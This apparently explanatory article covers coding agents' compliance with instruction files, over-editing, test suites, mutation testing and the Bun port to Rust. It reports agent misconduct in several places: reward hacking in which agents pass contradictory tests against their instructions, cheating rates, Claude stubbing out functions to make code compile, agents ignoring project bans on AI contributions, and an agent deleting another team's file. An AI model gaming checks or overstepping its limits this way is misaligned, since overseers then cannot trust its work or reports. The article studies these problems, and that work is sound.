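| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify ...") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify ...") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. Both open models ran in a different scaffold from the Claude models, which may partly explain their low scores. Each style had only one sentence, so another prohibition might do better. The result is still a concern for security because people tend to write security rules as conditions or prohibitions, such as "if a file name comes from a user, validate it" or "never write outside the documents folder."

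Counting only perfect sessions makes the scores look low. If an agent has a 98% chance of adding the comment to each function, independently, it gets all 15 functions in a session right only 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵). But the strict count is appropriate for a security rule, because an attacker needs only one function that breaks it.

McMillan tested whether features of the instruction file could raise compliance, using almost the same rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. Files ranged from 25 to 500 lines, and the rule appeared at the top, at the bottom or in between. Some sessions had extra instruction files, and in some of those a second file contradicted the rule. None of these variations made a detectable difference to compliance.

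Compliance did fall as a session went on. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it would include the comment fell by about 5.6%. An agent that starts at 90% compliance, or odds of 9 to 1, would be at 9 × 0.944¹⁴ ≈ 4 to 1, or 80%, fourteen functions later. The actual decline was less regular, with much of it in the first few functions, and one of the three longer tasks didn't show it. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis instead of predicting it, so it needs confirming. If it holds up, a standing rule is least reliable in long unsupervised sessions.

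An arbitrary comment is easy to count, but real rules have purposes that an agent might recognise. Voria and colleagues wrote scripts that checked 2,053 real instructions from public projects against the code that agents later committed there. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some.

These numbers are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, so their score could only be 0% or 100%. The researchers also inspected a sample of their scripts and found that 71.3% correctly tested the instruction. Still, among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were at one extreme or the other, so a team that sees its agent obey a few rules can't assume that it obeys the rest. Only 18 of the tested instructions concerned security, which is too few to draw conclusions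 from.

### What one clause in a prompt can do

The best evidence that a prompt can restrain an agent comes from a study of over-generation. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions and asked models to repair them. Because they had made the bugs themselves, they knew the smallest fix for each function, which never touched more than two lines. In one example, changing one line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation and other processing that no test required. Both fixes passed the same five tests.

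They measured this with edit distance. If C is the function with the bug, G the known fix and M the model's version, then

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C),

where d counts the code tokens (names, operators, brackets and so on) that have to change to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. For example, suppose a function has 100 tokens and the known fix replaces one of them. A model that replaces 20 has an excess of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

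Half of the trials used a prompt that ended by asking the model to fix and complete the function. In the other half, the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". This clause cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the excess fell in all 50 model configurations. Added cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard branches and nesting make code to follow, fell by 26.6%, and the share of functions that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, but barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

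About two-thirds of the excess remained, however, and not all of it was harmless. The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify 530 of the largest passing repairs. Unrequested checks and fallbacks appeared in 64.2% of them. In 34.7%, the repair changed the function's return value or side effects, and the tests still passed. Reviewers most need to see these edits, although other models agreed only moderately with GPT-5.5 about this category.

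Zhu and colleagues also tried to build the habit into a model through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with this reward:

reward = 0.1 − excess if the tests pass, and −0.2 if they fail.

Under this rule, a working fix with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a broken one. After training, the model repaired 78.2% of bugs of kinds it had not trained on, with an average excess of 0.050. When the researchers rewarded only passing tests, it repaired 73.5% with an excess of 0.189. This is close to the missing experiment described in the previous section, since the same model was trained with and without a penalty on length. It shows that edits stay large when only passing tests is rewarded, but not that such rewards made them large in the first place.

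Training the model to imitate minimal fixes worked much less well. The model trained this way repaired 93.2% of bugs of familiar kinds but only 45.8% of new kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning barely changed that score. Its benefits also carried over to real bugs in Java programs, where it roughly halved the excess with little effect on the share of bugs repaired. That share was only about 7%, though, so the model was far from a useful repair tool.

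### Why similar requests barely shrink repository patches

Among the SWE-bench systems that Luo and colleagues compared, those instructed to keep changes small wrote patches no shorter than the others'. This differs from Zhu and colleagues' result partly because their task was easier. Their functions averaged ten lines, and the model answered once without running anything, so it had no failed attempts or test scripts to leave behind. Asking an agent to preserve existing code discourages needless rewriting, but it doesn't cover deleting a script the agent created twenty steps earlier.

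The comparisons also differ in quality. Zhu and colleagues changed only one clause. Luo and colleagues compared whole systems, and a system's developers may have added a minimality instruction because its patches were too long, so the Luo result is weak evidence that the instruction has no effect. Orlanski and colleagues held the model fixed, and their anti-slop prompt made the code cleaner. The natural next experiment would be to give the same agent the same repository tasks with and without the preservation clause.

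The clause also belongs in a prompt more than in an instruction file, because it suits bugs with small fixes. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out new features and restructuring, which are meant to involve larger changes. In an instruction file, the clause would apply to those tasks too, and a standing instruction to change as little as possible might discourage an agent from adding the path check that the zip importer needs.

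### What Anthropic removed from its system prompt

A system prompt has the same problem as an instruction file, but on a larger scale, because it applies to every user's projects. In July 2026, Anthropic reported removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Its main example is about comments. In the old prompt, Anthropic told Claude to "default to writing no comments", limited any comment to one short line, and ruled out planning documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic knew that this was sometimes wrong, since some users want more documentation and some complicated code needs a long explanation, but accepted those errors because older models wrote so many bad comments without the rule. In the new prompt, Anthropic uses the instruction "Write code that reads like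 the surrounding code" and asks Claude to match that code's comments, naming and idiom.

The new instruction gives the agent a standard that varies with the project, so it doesn't need a list of exceptions, but it relies on the surrounding code being worth copying. If a project's older upload functions never check the path, an agent that matches them may leave out the check too.

Anthropic similarly advises developers to describe briefly in CLAUDE.md what the project is for, leave out anything obvious from the code, and use most of the space for "gotchas", such as a rule that all type definitions live in one file. This fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that files add little when they repeat existing documentation.

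Less of this advice applies to security. Anthropic doesn't say what its coding evaluations measure, and if they mainly check whether the code works, removing a security rule might not lower the scores. The company also moved its detailed instructions on verification and code review out of the system prompt and into skills. This saves space when a task doesn't need them, but the agent reads them only if it judges them relevant. Anthropic still recommends tight constraints in "highly important areas".

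### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare the same instruction in an always-loaded file and in a prompt, using the same agent and tasks. Khatri's experiment comes close by accident, because the text of AGENTS.md went into Claude Code's system prompt but into Codex's user prompt. The agents also differ, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of placement.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It tested how four agents followed open-source projects' rules about AI contributions under three conditions: with the rule only in the project's policy file, with a reminder, and with the rule quoted to the agent. Some rules required an extra step, such as disclosing that an AI had written the code. Reminders and quotations raised disclosure for three of the four agents, and with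 the rule quoted, it reached 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5.

Without a reminder, agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so the comparison was mostly between a rule the agent had seen and one it hadn't. It therefore doesn't show that prompts work better than instruction files. If the scaffold loads an instruction file automatically, the agent sees the rule without having to open the file.

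Under the other rules, agents should not have completed the task, but they nearly always did, and quoting the rule in the prompt barely helped. Some projects ban AI contributions, so the correct response was to decline. No agent declined when the ban was only in the policy file. When the prompt quoted the ban, three agents still never declined, and GPT-5.5 declined 10% of the time. No agent in any condition followed the rules that required it to hand the work over.

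### Where to put an instruction, and when to add a check

The evidence supports putting the requirements of one task in its prompt, where they can be specific and can't affect other work, and putting project-wide facts that are hard to discover in the instruction file. These facts include which command runs the tests, how long they take, and which function to use for saving files. Anything that must hold every time also needs an automatic check, wherever the developer writes it down.

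*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested how much such checks add. Sharma generated instruction files for the 12 projects in SWE-bench Lite from their existing documentation and settings, then used models to turn the rules into 788 checks. Some blocked forbidden commands before they ran. Others searched the code for forbidden patterns or looked for modules that imported each other in the wrong direction. When a check failed, the agent received the reason and could try again, for up to five rounds. With only the instruction file, 67.0% of final patches had no violations. With the checks, 88.3% had none, and the share of issues the agent solved rose from 53.0% to 57.3%. Feedback from a second model that reviewed each patch against the file did worse than no feedback, at 50.3%.

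The same checks gave the agent its feedback and graded the result, so 88.3% is probably an overestimate. The checks also made mistakes. Human reviewers agreed with 82.8% of a sample of violations that the checks flagged in existing code. More than a tenth of patches still broke a rule after the feedback, so a check for an important rule should be able to block the merge as well as advise the agent.

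Claude Code supports some of this through hooks, which are small programs that the scaffold runs at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* recommends them for automation that must run the same way every time, such as running style checkers or blocking commands. A hook that rejects any command containing `git push` works whether or not the model follows the rule, although an agent might find another command with the same effect. Withholding the password or key the agent would need to push is a stronger control.

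For the company with the zip importer, the division might look like this, supposing that its code has a function `storage.save()` that rejects unsafe paths:

| Instruction | Where to put it | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| No archive entry may end up outside the documents folder | Prompt for the importer | A test that imports a malicious archive |
| Save every uploaded file with `storage.save()` | Instruction file | A search for code that writes uploads any other way |
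| Run the tests with `uv run pytest` | Instruction file | Usually unnecessary |
| Keep this bug fix small | Prompt for the fix | A limit on changed lines that alerts a reviewer |
| Do not push code to the production server | Instruction file, to save wasted attempts | No production credentials in the agent's environment |

The security rule in the second row takes the form that the evidence favours. It directly instructs the agent to use something concrete, and it doesn't depend on the agent recognising an attack. A script can also check for violations. "Handle uploads securely" has none of these advantages.

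A search for forbidden code can still miss unsafe file writes. The agent might call `storage.save()` with the wrong folder, or extract the archive to a temporary location first and write outside the documents folder during that step. The test with the malicious archive would catch both because it checks where the files end up, but only if the archive really contains the attack. The agent's own test uses two ordinary documents, so it would pass with or without these flaws.

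## What a passing test suite shows

The zip importer's test tries one archive, and a much larger suite would still try only the archives someone put in it. Testing every input is impossible for almost any program. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need about 585 years. So anyone who relies on tests assumes that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. This is usually sensible, because a program handles most inputs the same way. An importer that handles `march.txt` will almost certainly handle `april.txt`. But the assumption is wrong for `../../app/settings.py`, which goes through the same lines of code but is written outside the intended folder.

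A pass also covers only what the test checks. If the importer saved both documents correctly but also copied them to a public web page, the test would still pass.

### How low a failure rate the passes imply

Under the right conditions, passing tests put an upper limit on how often a program fails. Suppose the company tries the importer on archives that customers have emailed in. The importer crashes on the first batch because it tries to write to a folder as if it were a file. The agent's test missed this bug because its archive contained only two files, while the common `zip -r` command also records an entry for each folder. The agent adds a check that skips folder entries. The company then picks 3,000 fresh archives at random, and all of them import correctly.

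Let p be the share of customers' archives on which the importer fails. The chance that n randomly chosen archives all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is tiny unless p is small. The largest p that still gives a clean run at least a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 passes, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a thousand uploads a day, that still allows one failed import every day. Getting the limit down to one in a million would take three million clean imports.

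The rule applies only if the archives are independent random draws from the same mix that customers will upload later, and if the test detects every failure. Handwritten test suites don't meet the first condition, since a developer chooses each case, often because it looks tricky. As evidence, 3,000 handwritten tests may therefore be much better or much worse than 3,000 random archives, and the formula can't show which. Strictly speaking, the count also goes back to zero whenever an agent edits the importer.

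Attackers violate the first condition because they choose which archive to send. Ordinary zip programs don't normally produce entries whose names begin with `../`, so hardly any customers will upload one. The company should therefore expect three million clean imports even if the vulnerability is present.

Randomly generated inputs have the same limitation as inputs collected from customers. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) examined programs that language models had translated from C into Rust. One of them, a file compressor from the Syzygy project, had passed tests on a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. By the rule of three, it fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs drawn that way. But given an empty file, it outputs nothing, whereas the original always writes a final block. Another million random inputs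 would not have found this, because they were all at least ten characters long.

The RustMap project's translation of the compressor bzip2 passed the project's tests, although it corrupts about half of all possible byte values, encodes runs of identical bytes wrongly, and crashes on a one-byte file. It passed because the tests used a narrow set of inputs and a forgiving check, which ran the compressed output through a recovery tool for damaged files before decompressing it.

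### Patches that pass and are wrong

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) was an early study of how often agents' patches that pass the tests are still wrong. It collected 877 patches from three leading systems of the time (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands), all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

For each issue, the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed it. When the researchers also ran all the projects' other tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed at least one that the developers' fix passed. In one case, an agent had changed how the web framework Django encodes login sessions in an older format, and Django's existing decoder could not read the result. Anyone checking an agent's patch can catch such failures with little effort by running the whole suite.

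To find wrong patches that pass even the full test suite, the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff. It looks for a test that passes with the developers' fix and fails with the agent's, or the other way round. It first traces which functions the project's tests call on their way to the changed code. For up to ten of these functions, it gives a language model both patches and some surrounding code, and asks for tests that distinguish the patches. It then runs each test that does 20 times on both versions and discards any whose results vary between runs of the same version.

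PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the issues didn't specify how the code should behave where the two patches differed.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are certainly wrong. Another 23 patches failed the full suite even though PatchDiff found no differences in them, bringing the total to 97 of 877, or 11%. This is closer to a minimum than a best guess. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%. PatchDiff, which used the small model GPT-4o mini, probably missed some differences too. The uncertainty comes mostly from missing specifications, and more testing can't resolve it.

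One of the wrong patches resembles a security failure. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When users switched off automatic evaluation, the check also rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected the check, but CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. The patch passed the benchmark's tests because none of them tried an imaginary point with evaluation off. An agent could similarly respond to a complaint that a login page rejects valid users by skipping the login check, and tests that try only valid users would pass.

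Eight of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because they changed behaviour that the developers' fix didn't. The full test suite missed 11 of the 22.

Someone who knows a project well can settle some of the cases that outside researchers can't. In METR's merge study, four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the ag

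' patches that passed the benchmark.

That half is not a failure rate in Wang and colleagues' sense, because maintainers also reject working code for its style. The agents had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standard. It also didn't ask the maintainers to look for vulnerabilities, so a patch they accepted could still be insecure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

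### Correct patches that fail

A test suite can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks.

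The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that only one particular implementation could pass. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so an agent that fixes only that bug fails.

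The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which it picked from those most likely to have flaws. It comes to 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR found much less of this problem. Its maintainers also reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a patch worth accepting for only one. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's finding because it covers so few issues, from only three projects, and both results could easily be true of the tasks each team examined.

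OpenAI's other reason for giving up the benchmark was that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or the developers' fixes from memory. In one Django task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's later development. Memorization makes a benchmark unreliable as a measure of skill, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to merge a patch, because a fix can be correct even if the model memorized it.

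OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, but some have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. Engineers most often chose weak tests as the problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review identified weak tests as the problem in 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

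A test suite can be too strict and too weak at once. A test for the importer might require a helper function to be named `safe_extract` but never try a malicious archive. Overly strict tests are annoying, but they produce failures that someone can investigate. Weak tests are more dangerous for security because no failure prompts anyone to look for the problem. Developers therefore need a way to measure how much a suite would catch.

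### Coverage and mutation testing

The usual measure is line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run at least once during the tests. After the repair for folder entries, the importer has seven lines:

```python
for entry in archive.infolist():
    if entry.is_dir():
        continue
    target = os.path.join(docs_dir, entry.filename)
    os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
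    with open(target, "wb") as f:
        f.write(archive.read(entry))
```

Testing with one ordinary archive that contains a folder and a document runs all seven lines, so coverage is 100%. The code is still vulnerable, but coverage doesn't reveal this because a malicious file name would run the same lines with a different value in `entry.filename`.

The path check from the section on over-generation adds three lines to the importer, bringing it to ten. Importing an ordinary archive runs every line except the one that raises the error, so the secure importer has 90% coverage and the vulnerable one has 100%. A team that only required high coverage would prefer the vulnerable version, but a developer who looked at the missed line would see that nobody had tested an archive the importer should reject.

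Coverage is most useful as a list of code that the tests did not run. It is poor evidence that the lines that did run are correct, since a test can run a line without checking its effect. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* gives an example from another translation project, His2Trans. A function in the original program appends the first n characters of a text, so asking for one character of "hello" adds "h". The translated function ignores n and adds "hello". A test that appends a whole word runs the entire function and passes.

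Wang and colleagues also tried CoverUp, a tool that has a language model write tests to cover more code, on 133 of the plausible patches. It produced tests for 40, and none of those tests revealed a difference from the developers' fix. PatchDiff, using the same model, found differences for 56 of the 133. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CoverUp had trouble setting up many of the projects and did not get their existing tests as examples. But it suggests that asking for tests that break a particular patch works better than asking for tests that run more lines.

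Mutation testing measures whether tests notice when the code is wrong. A tool makes a small change to the program, called a mutant, and runs the suite. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. If everything passes, the mutant survives, and the developer has found a mistake that the tests would miss. The tool repeats this for many mutants and reports

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants tried.

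Here are four mutants of the secure importer, with a test that imports an ordinary archive and checks the contents of the documents:

| Change to the secure importer | Result of the ordinary test |
|---|---|
| Don't create missing folders | Fails, because there is nowhere to put `reports/march.txt` |
| Write nothing to the new file | Fails, because the documents are empty |
| Change `!= root` to `== root` | Fails, because the importer rejects ordinary documents |
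| Delete the path check | Passes |

The mutation score is 3/4, and the surviving mutant shows which test is missing. Once the developer adds a test that the importer refuses an archive with an entry named `../../app/settings.py`, the score is 4/4.

The vulnerable importer has no path check for a mutation tool to delete. The first two changes still apply, and the ordinary test detects both, so the suite gets a perfect score. Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects changes to existing code, so it can't reveal the missing check that makes the importer vulnerable.

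The changes are also usually simple and mechanical, while real mistakes can be subtler. Suppose an agent later replaces the path check with the tidier `target.startswith(root)`. This still blocks the attack on the settings file, so the new test passes. But if the documents folder is `/srv/docs`, the check also accepts an entry named `../docs-old/plan.txt`, which ends up in `/srv/docs-old`, a different folder whose path starts with the same characters. Testing with one malicious archive is much better than testing with none, but it covers only one way of getting out of the folder.

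Mutation testing is also slow. Running a ten-minute suite on a thousand mutants takes nearly seven days of computing, though a team can greatly reduce this by mutating only the lines in the patch and running only the tests that reach them. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them, and a person may have to work out which surviving mutants matter.

### The port of Bun to Rust

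Tests are most convincing when there are many of them and they existed before the agent started. Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, had such a suite. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original was 535,496 lines long, the translation took 11 days, and the patch added about a million lines. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work would have taken three engineers a year. His account is unusually detailed, but he has a stake in the project because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

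A million-line patch is too long for anyone to read carefully. Sumner read a good deal of it side by side with the Zig code and had separate Claude agents review every change, but the decision to merge depended heavily on the tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and work by using Bun, so the same tests could run on both versions without translation. Unlike most agent tasks, this one also had a clear specification, which was that the new program should do what the old one did.

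On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 assertions, or individual checks. Sumner reports that the agents skipped or deleted none of them, and confirmed by hand that the tests were running. Sumner had reason to check, because earlier in the project, when asked to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Code with empty functions can compile, but it will fail any test that needs those functions to do something. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner merged the port once the suite passed on every platform.

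A program with large parts missing or broken could not have passed the test suite, and the Rust port of Bun soon worked well enough for demanding use. Claude Code began running on it on June 17. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, checked this independently by searching an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files. According to Sumner, startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

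The port also had 19 known regressions by July 8, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. Sumner's team had fixed all of them by then, and the ones Sumner describes show how they got past so many assertions:

- In Zig, code inside Bun's assertions always runs. In Rust, the compiler removes the contents of a `debug_assert!` from the version that users get. One of these contained a step that the development server needed, so the feature worked in debugging builds and broke in the released form.
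- Decoding a certain kind of text file with an odd number of bytes crashed the whole program. The Zig version had ignored the extra byte.
- An agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

Each occurred only under a condition that the suite didn't reproduce, such as a particular build, an odd length or an enormous project. The crash could also matter for security, because if a server decoded uploaded files this way, anyone could have stopped it with one malformed file.

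The nineteen regressions, few for a million lines, are only those found in under two months, before any stable release. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, doubted that the rewrite was complete. By July 27, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a tagged release, and the number of open pull requests from its coding bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Many of those may be improvements or duplicates, so the total isn't a count of bugs. The stable release came on August 20, three months after the merge. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), the notes for an October update, lists fixes for 166 more issues without separating those the port caused from older ones, so the final number of regressions is unknown.

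Passing the suite showed much less about security, because the Zig version had used the same suite and still contained serious memory errors. The bugs the team fixed in the last Zig release include writes outside the program's reserved memory and uses of memory it had already freed, both of which attackers can sometimes exploit. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in that release that the Rust version fixes. A new program that passes the same tests as the old one could still have the same vulnerabilities. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors in most of the code, but that guarantee doesn't come from the tests.

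The team evidently didn't think the passing suite was enough either. After the merge, it put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and began running Bun's parsers on huge numbers of generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. It also widened the specification with tests from Node.js, the most common program for running JavaScript on servers, which Bun is meant to replace. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports adding 1,517 tests from Node.js's suite to those that run on every change. Bun still fails some of Node.js's other tests, so passing all of its own tests never showed that it was fully compatible with Node.js.

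Few agent tasks start with anything like Bun's suite. The zip importer was a new feature, so it had no older version to compare against and no existing tests. The only test of an import was one the agent had written for its own code.

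## What changes when the agent writes the tests

The agent that wrote the zip importer also chose what its test would check. Such a test can catch slips, as this one did with the missing `reports` folder, but not a misunderstanding of what the code should do. The agent would base the test's expected result on the same misunderstanding.

Suppose the company next asks for an access rule: "Let support staff open a customer's documents while they are handling the customer's ticket." The developer means that only the employee assigned to the ticket gets access. The agent takes "they" to mean the support team as a whole and writes:

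```python
def can_open(employee, customer):
    return employee.role == "support" and customer.has_open_ticket
```

For its test, the agent invents two support employees, Omar and Priya, and a sales employee, Sam. Omar is handling a ticket for a customer called Dana. Another customer, Eli, has no ticket.

```python
def test_can_open():
    assert can_open(omar, dana)
    assert can_open(priya, dana)      # anyone in support
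    assert not can_open(priya, eli)   # no open ticket
    assert not can_open(sam, dana)    # not in support
```

Anyone who steals one support employee's password can now read the documents of every customer with an open ticket, yet everything passes. The test also looks careful, because it covers people who should get in and people who shouldn't, runs every line, and would fail if a mutation tool deleted either condition.

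The assertion about Priya also makes the mistake harder to fix. If someone later corrects `can_open`, the test will fail, and an agent told to get the tests passing may put the error back.

Some invented numbers show how much evidence the company loses. Say there is a 10% chance that the agent misread the rule. Its own test passes either way, so after the pass the chance is still 10%. Now let a second person, who hasn't seen the code, write the test from the same request. This person also has a 10% chance of misreading it, independently of the agent, and we can assume the worst, that everyone who misreads it does so in the same way. The test then passes if both are right or both are wrong, and

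P(misread | pass) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%.

Much of that improvement depends on the second author's errors being independent of the agent's. If the second author is wrong 10% of the time overall, but repeats the agent's misreading in half the cases where the agent makes one, the result is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.85), or about 5.6%. A second session of the same model may well be closer to this case.

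### Agents with only their own tests to go on

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025; since revised with newer models) gave agents 307 plain-language descriptions of small programs, with no existing code or tests. Each description had two hidden test suites, one for function and one for security. Language models proposed the tests, and people checked and extended them. An agent succeeded only if its program passed every test in both suites.

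Averaged over Python, C++ and JavaScript, Codex succeeded on 15.6% of tasks, the open-source agent OpenHands on 6.4% and Claude Code on 2.9%. The Python results can be set beside those of models that simply wrote the program in one go:

| System (Python tasks) | All functional tests | All security tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 50.7% | 24.3% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 29.6% | 9.5% |
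| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 19.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, no agent | 38.6% | 34.5% | 14.8% |
| Opus 4.7, no agent | 33.9% | 24.0% | 10.2% |

Claude Code did worse than its model did without the loop. Codex and OpenHands ran the same model, so the large gap between them comes from the scaffold.

Patir and colleagues looked through the agents' records for an explanation. Much of the activity was housekeeping suited to an existing project, such as searching an empty folder for AGENTS.md. When the agents did test their programs, they wrote the tests themselves and submitted once those passed. The researchers also examined ten security failures involving input checks. In nine of them, the program had a check that looked reasonable but missed the actual attack. An agent that has thought of only some attacks will write a check for those and then test it against the same ones.

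The scores understate how often the programs computed the right answer. In 14 of the 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined, the computation was sound, but the program had the wrong interface or returned its answer in a form that the hidden tests didn't accept. The task description often didn't specify which interface or format to use. The researchers also limit their conclusion to tasks like these. In a project with existing code and a real test suite, an agent gets feedback from tests it didn't write, and the loop may help much more.

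### How agents' tests compare with people's

Agents' tests are fairly good when judged by their form. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) collected 204,673 test files from GitHub pull requests, 179,732 of them from agents, and analysed the Python code with a script. The agent figures below come from a random sample the same size as the human set.

| Measure | People | Agents |
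|---|---|---|
| Strong assertions, such as a check for an exact value | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Average number of kinds of edge case in a file | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Average number of warning signs of inconsistent results in a file | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The first row is weak evidence. The script can't interpret Python's plain `assert` statement, which is the normal style in pytest, a popular testing tool. It found usable assertions in only 1,730 of the 24,941 human files, and the paper acknowledges that this rules out a direct comparison.

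The difference in edge cases is large enough to take more seriously. Agents passed zero to a function in 27.7% of files and people in 11.2%, with smaller gaps for empty lists and missing values. However, the script counts only values typed directly into a call, so it misses edge cases stored in a variable first. It also found no tests of −1, which Jhanglani and colleagues call a blind spot of both groups. More likely, the script missed those tests, because Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, and a search for the constant −1 finds nothing.

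The last row covers flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. The script counted likely causes, such as random numbers and file access. The zip importer's test has to write files, so it would add to the count even if it gave the same result every time. The researchers planned to run samples of the suspicious tests 100 times each but report no confirmed rate of flakiness.

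None of these measures depends on whether the expected result is right. The mistaken assertion about Priya would count as strong if it were written in Python's older `assertTrue(...)` style.

### Agents that satisfy the tests without doing the task

Agents sometimes make tests pass in ways that plainly go against the request, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is hard to measure because a wrong program that passes the tests may come from an agent that tried to follow the request and failed, for example by misreading a rule.

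*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by altering tests so that they contradicted the task description. If the right answer was 2, for example, the altered test might accept only 3. The researchers told agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests conflicted with it, so any agent that passed had violated its instructions. With one expected value altered, GPT-5 passed the tests on 76% of the tasks set in real projects, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems.

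Those models are old now. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own evaluations, reports that on a similar test of impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time and the later Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%.

Impossible tasks encourage cheating, and rates on ordinary work can be far lower. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, puts the cheating rate at 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that models from those two companies have the seven lowest rates, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Not all of the tracker's 25 scenarios involve tests. In one, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using.

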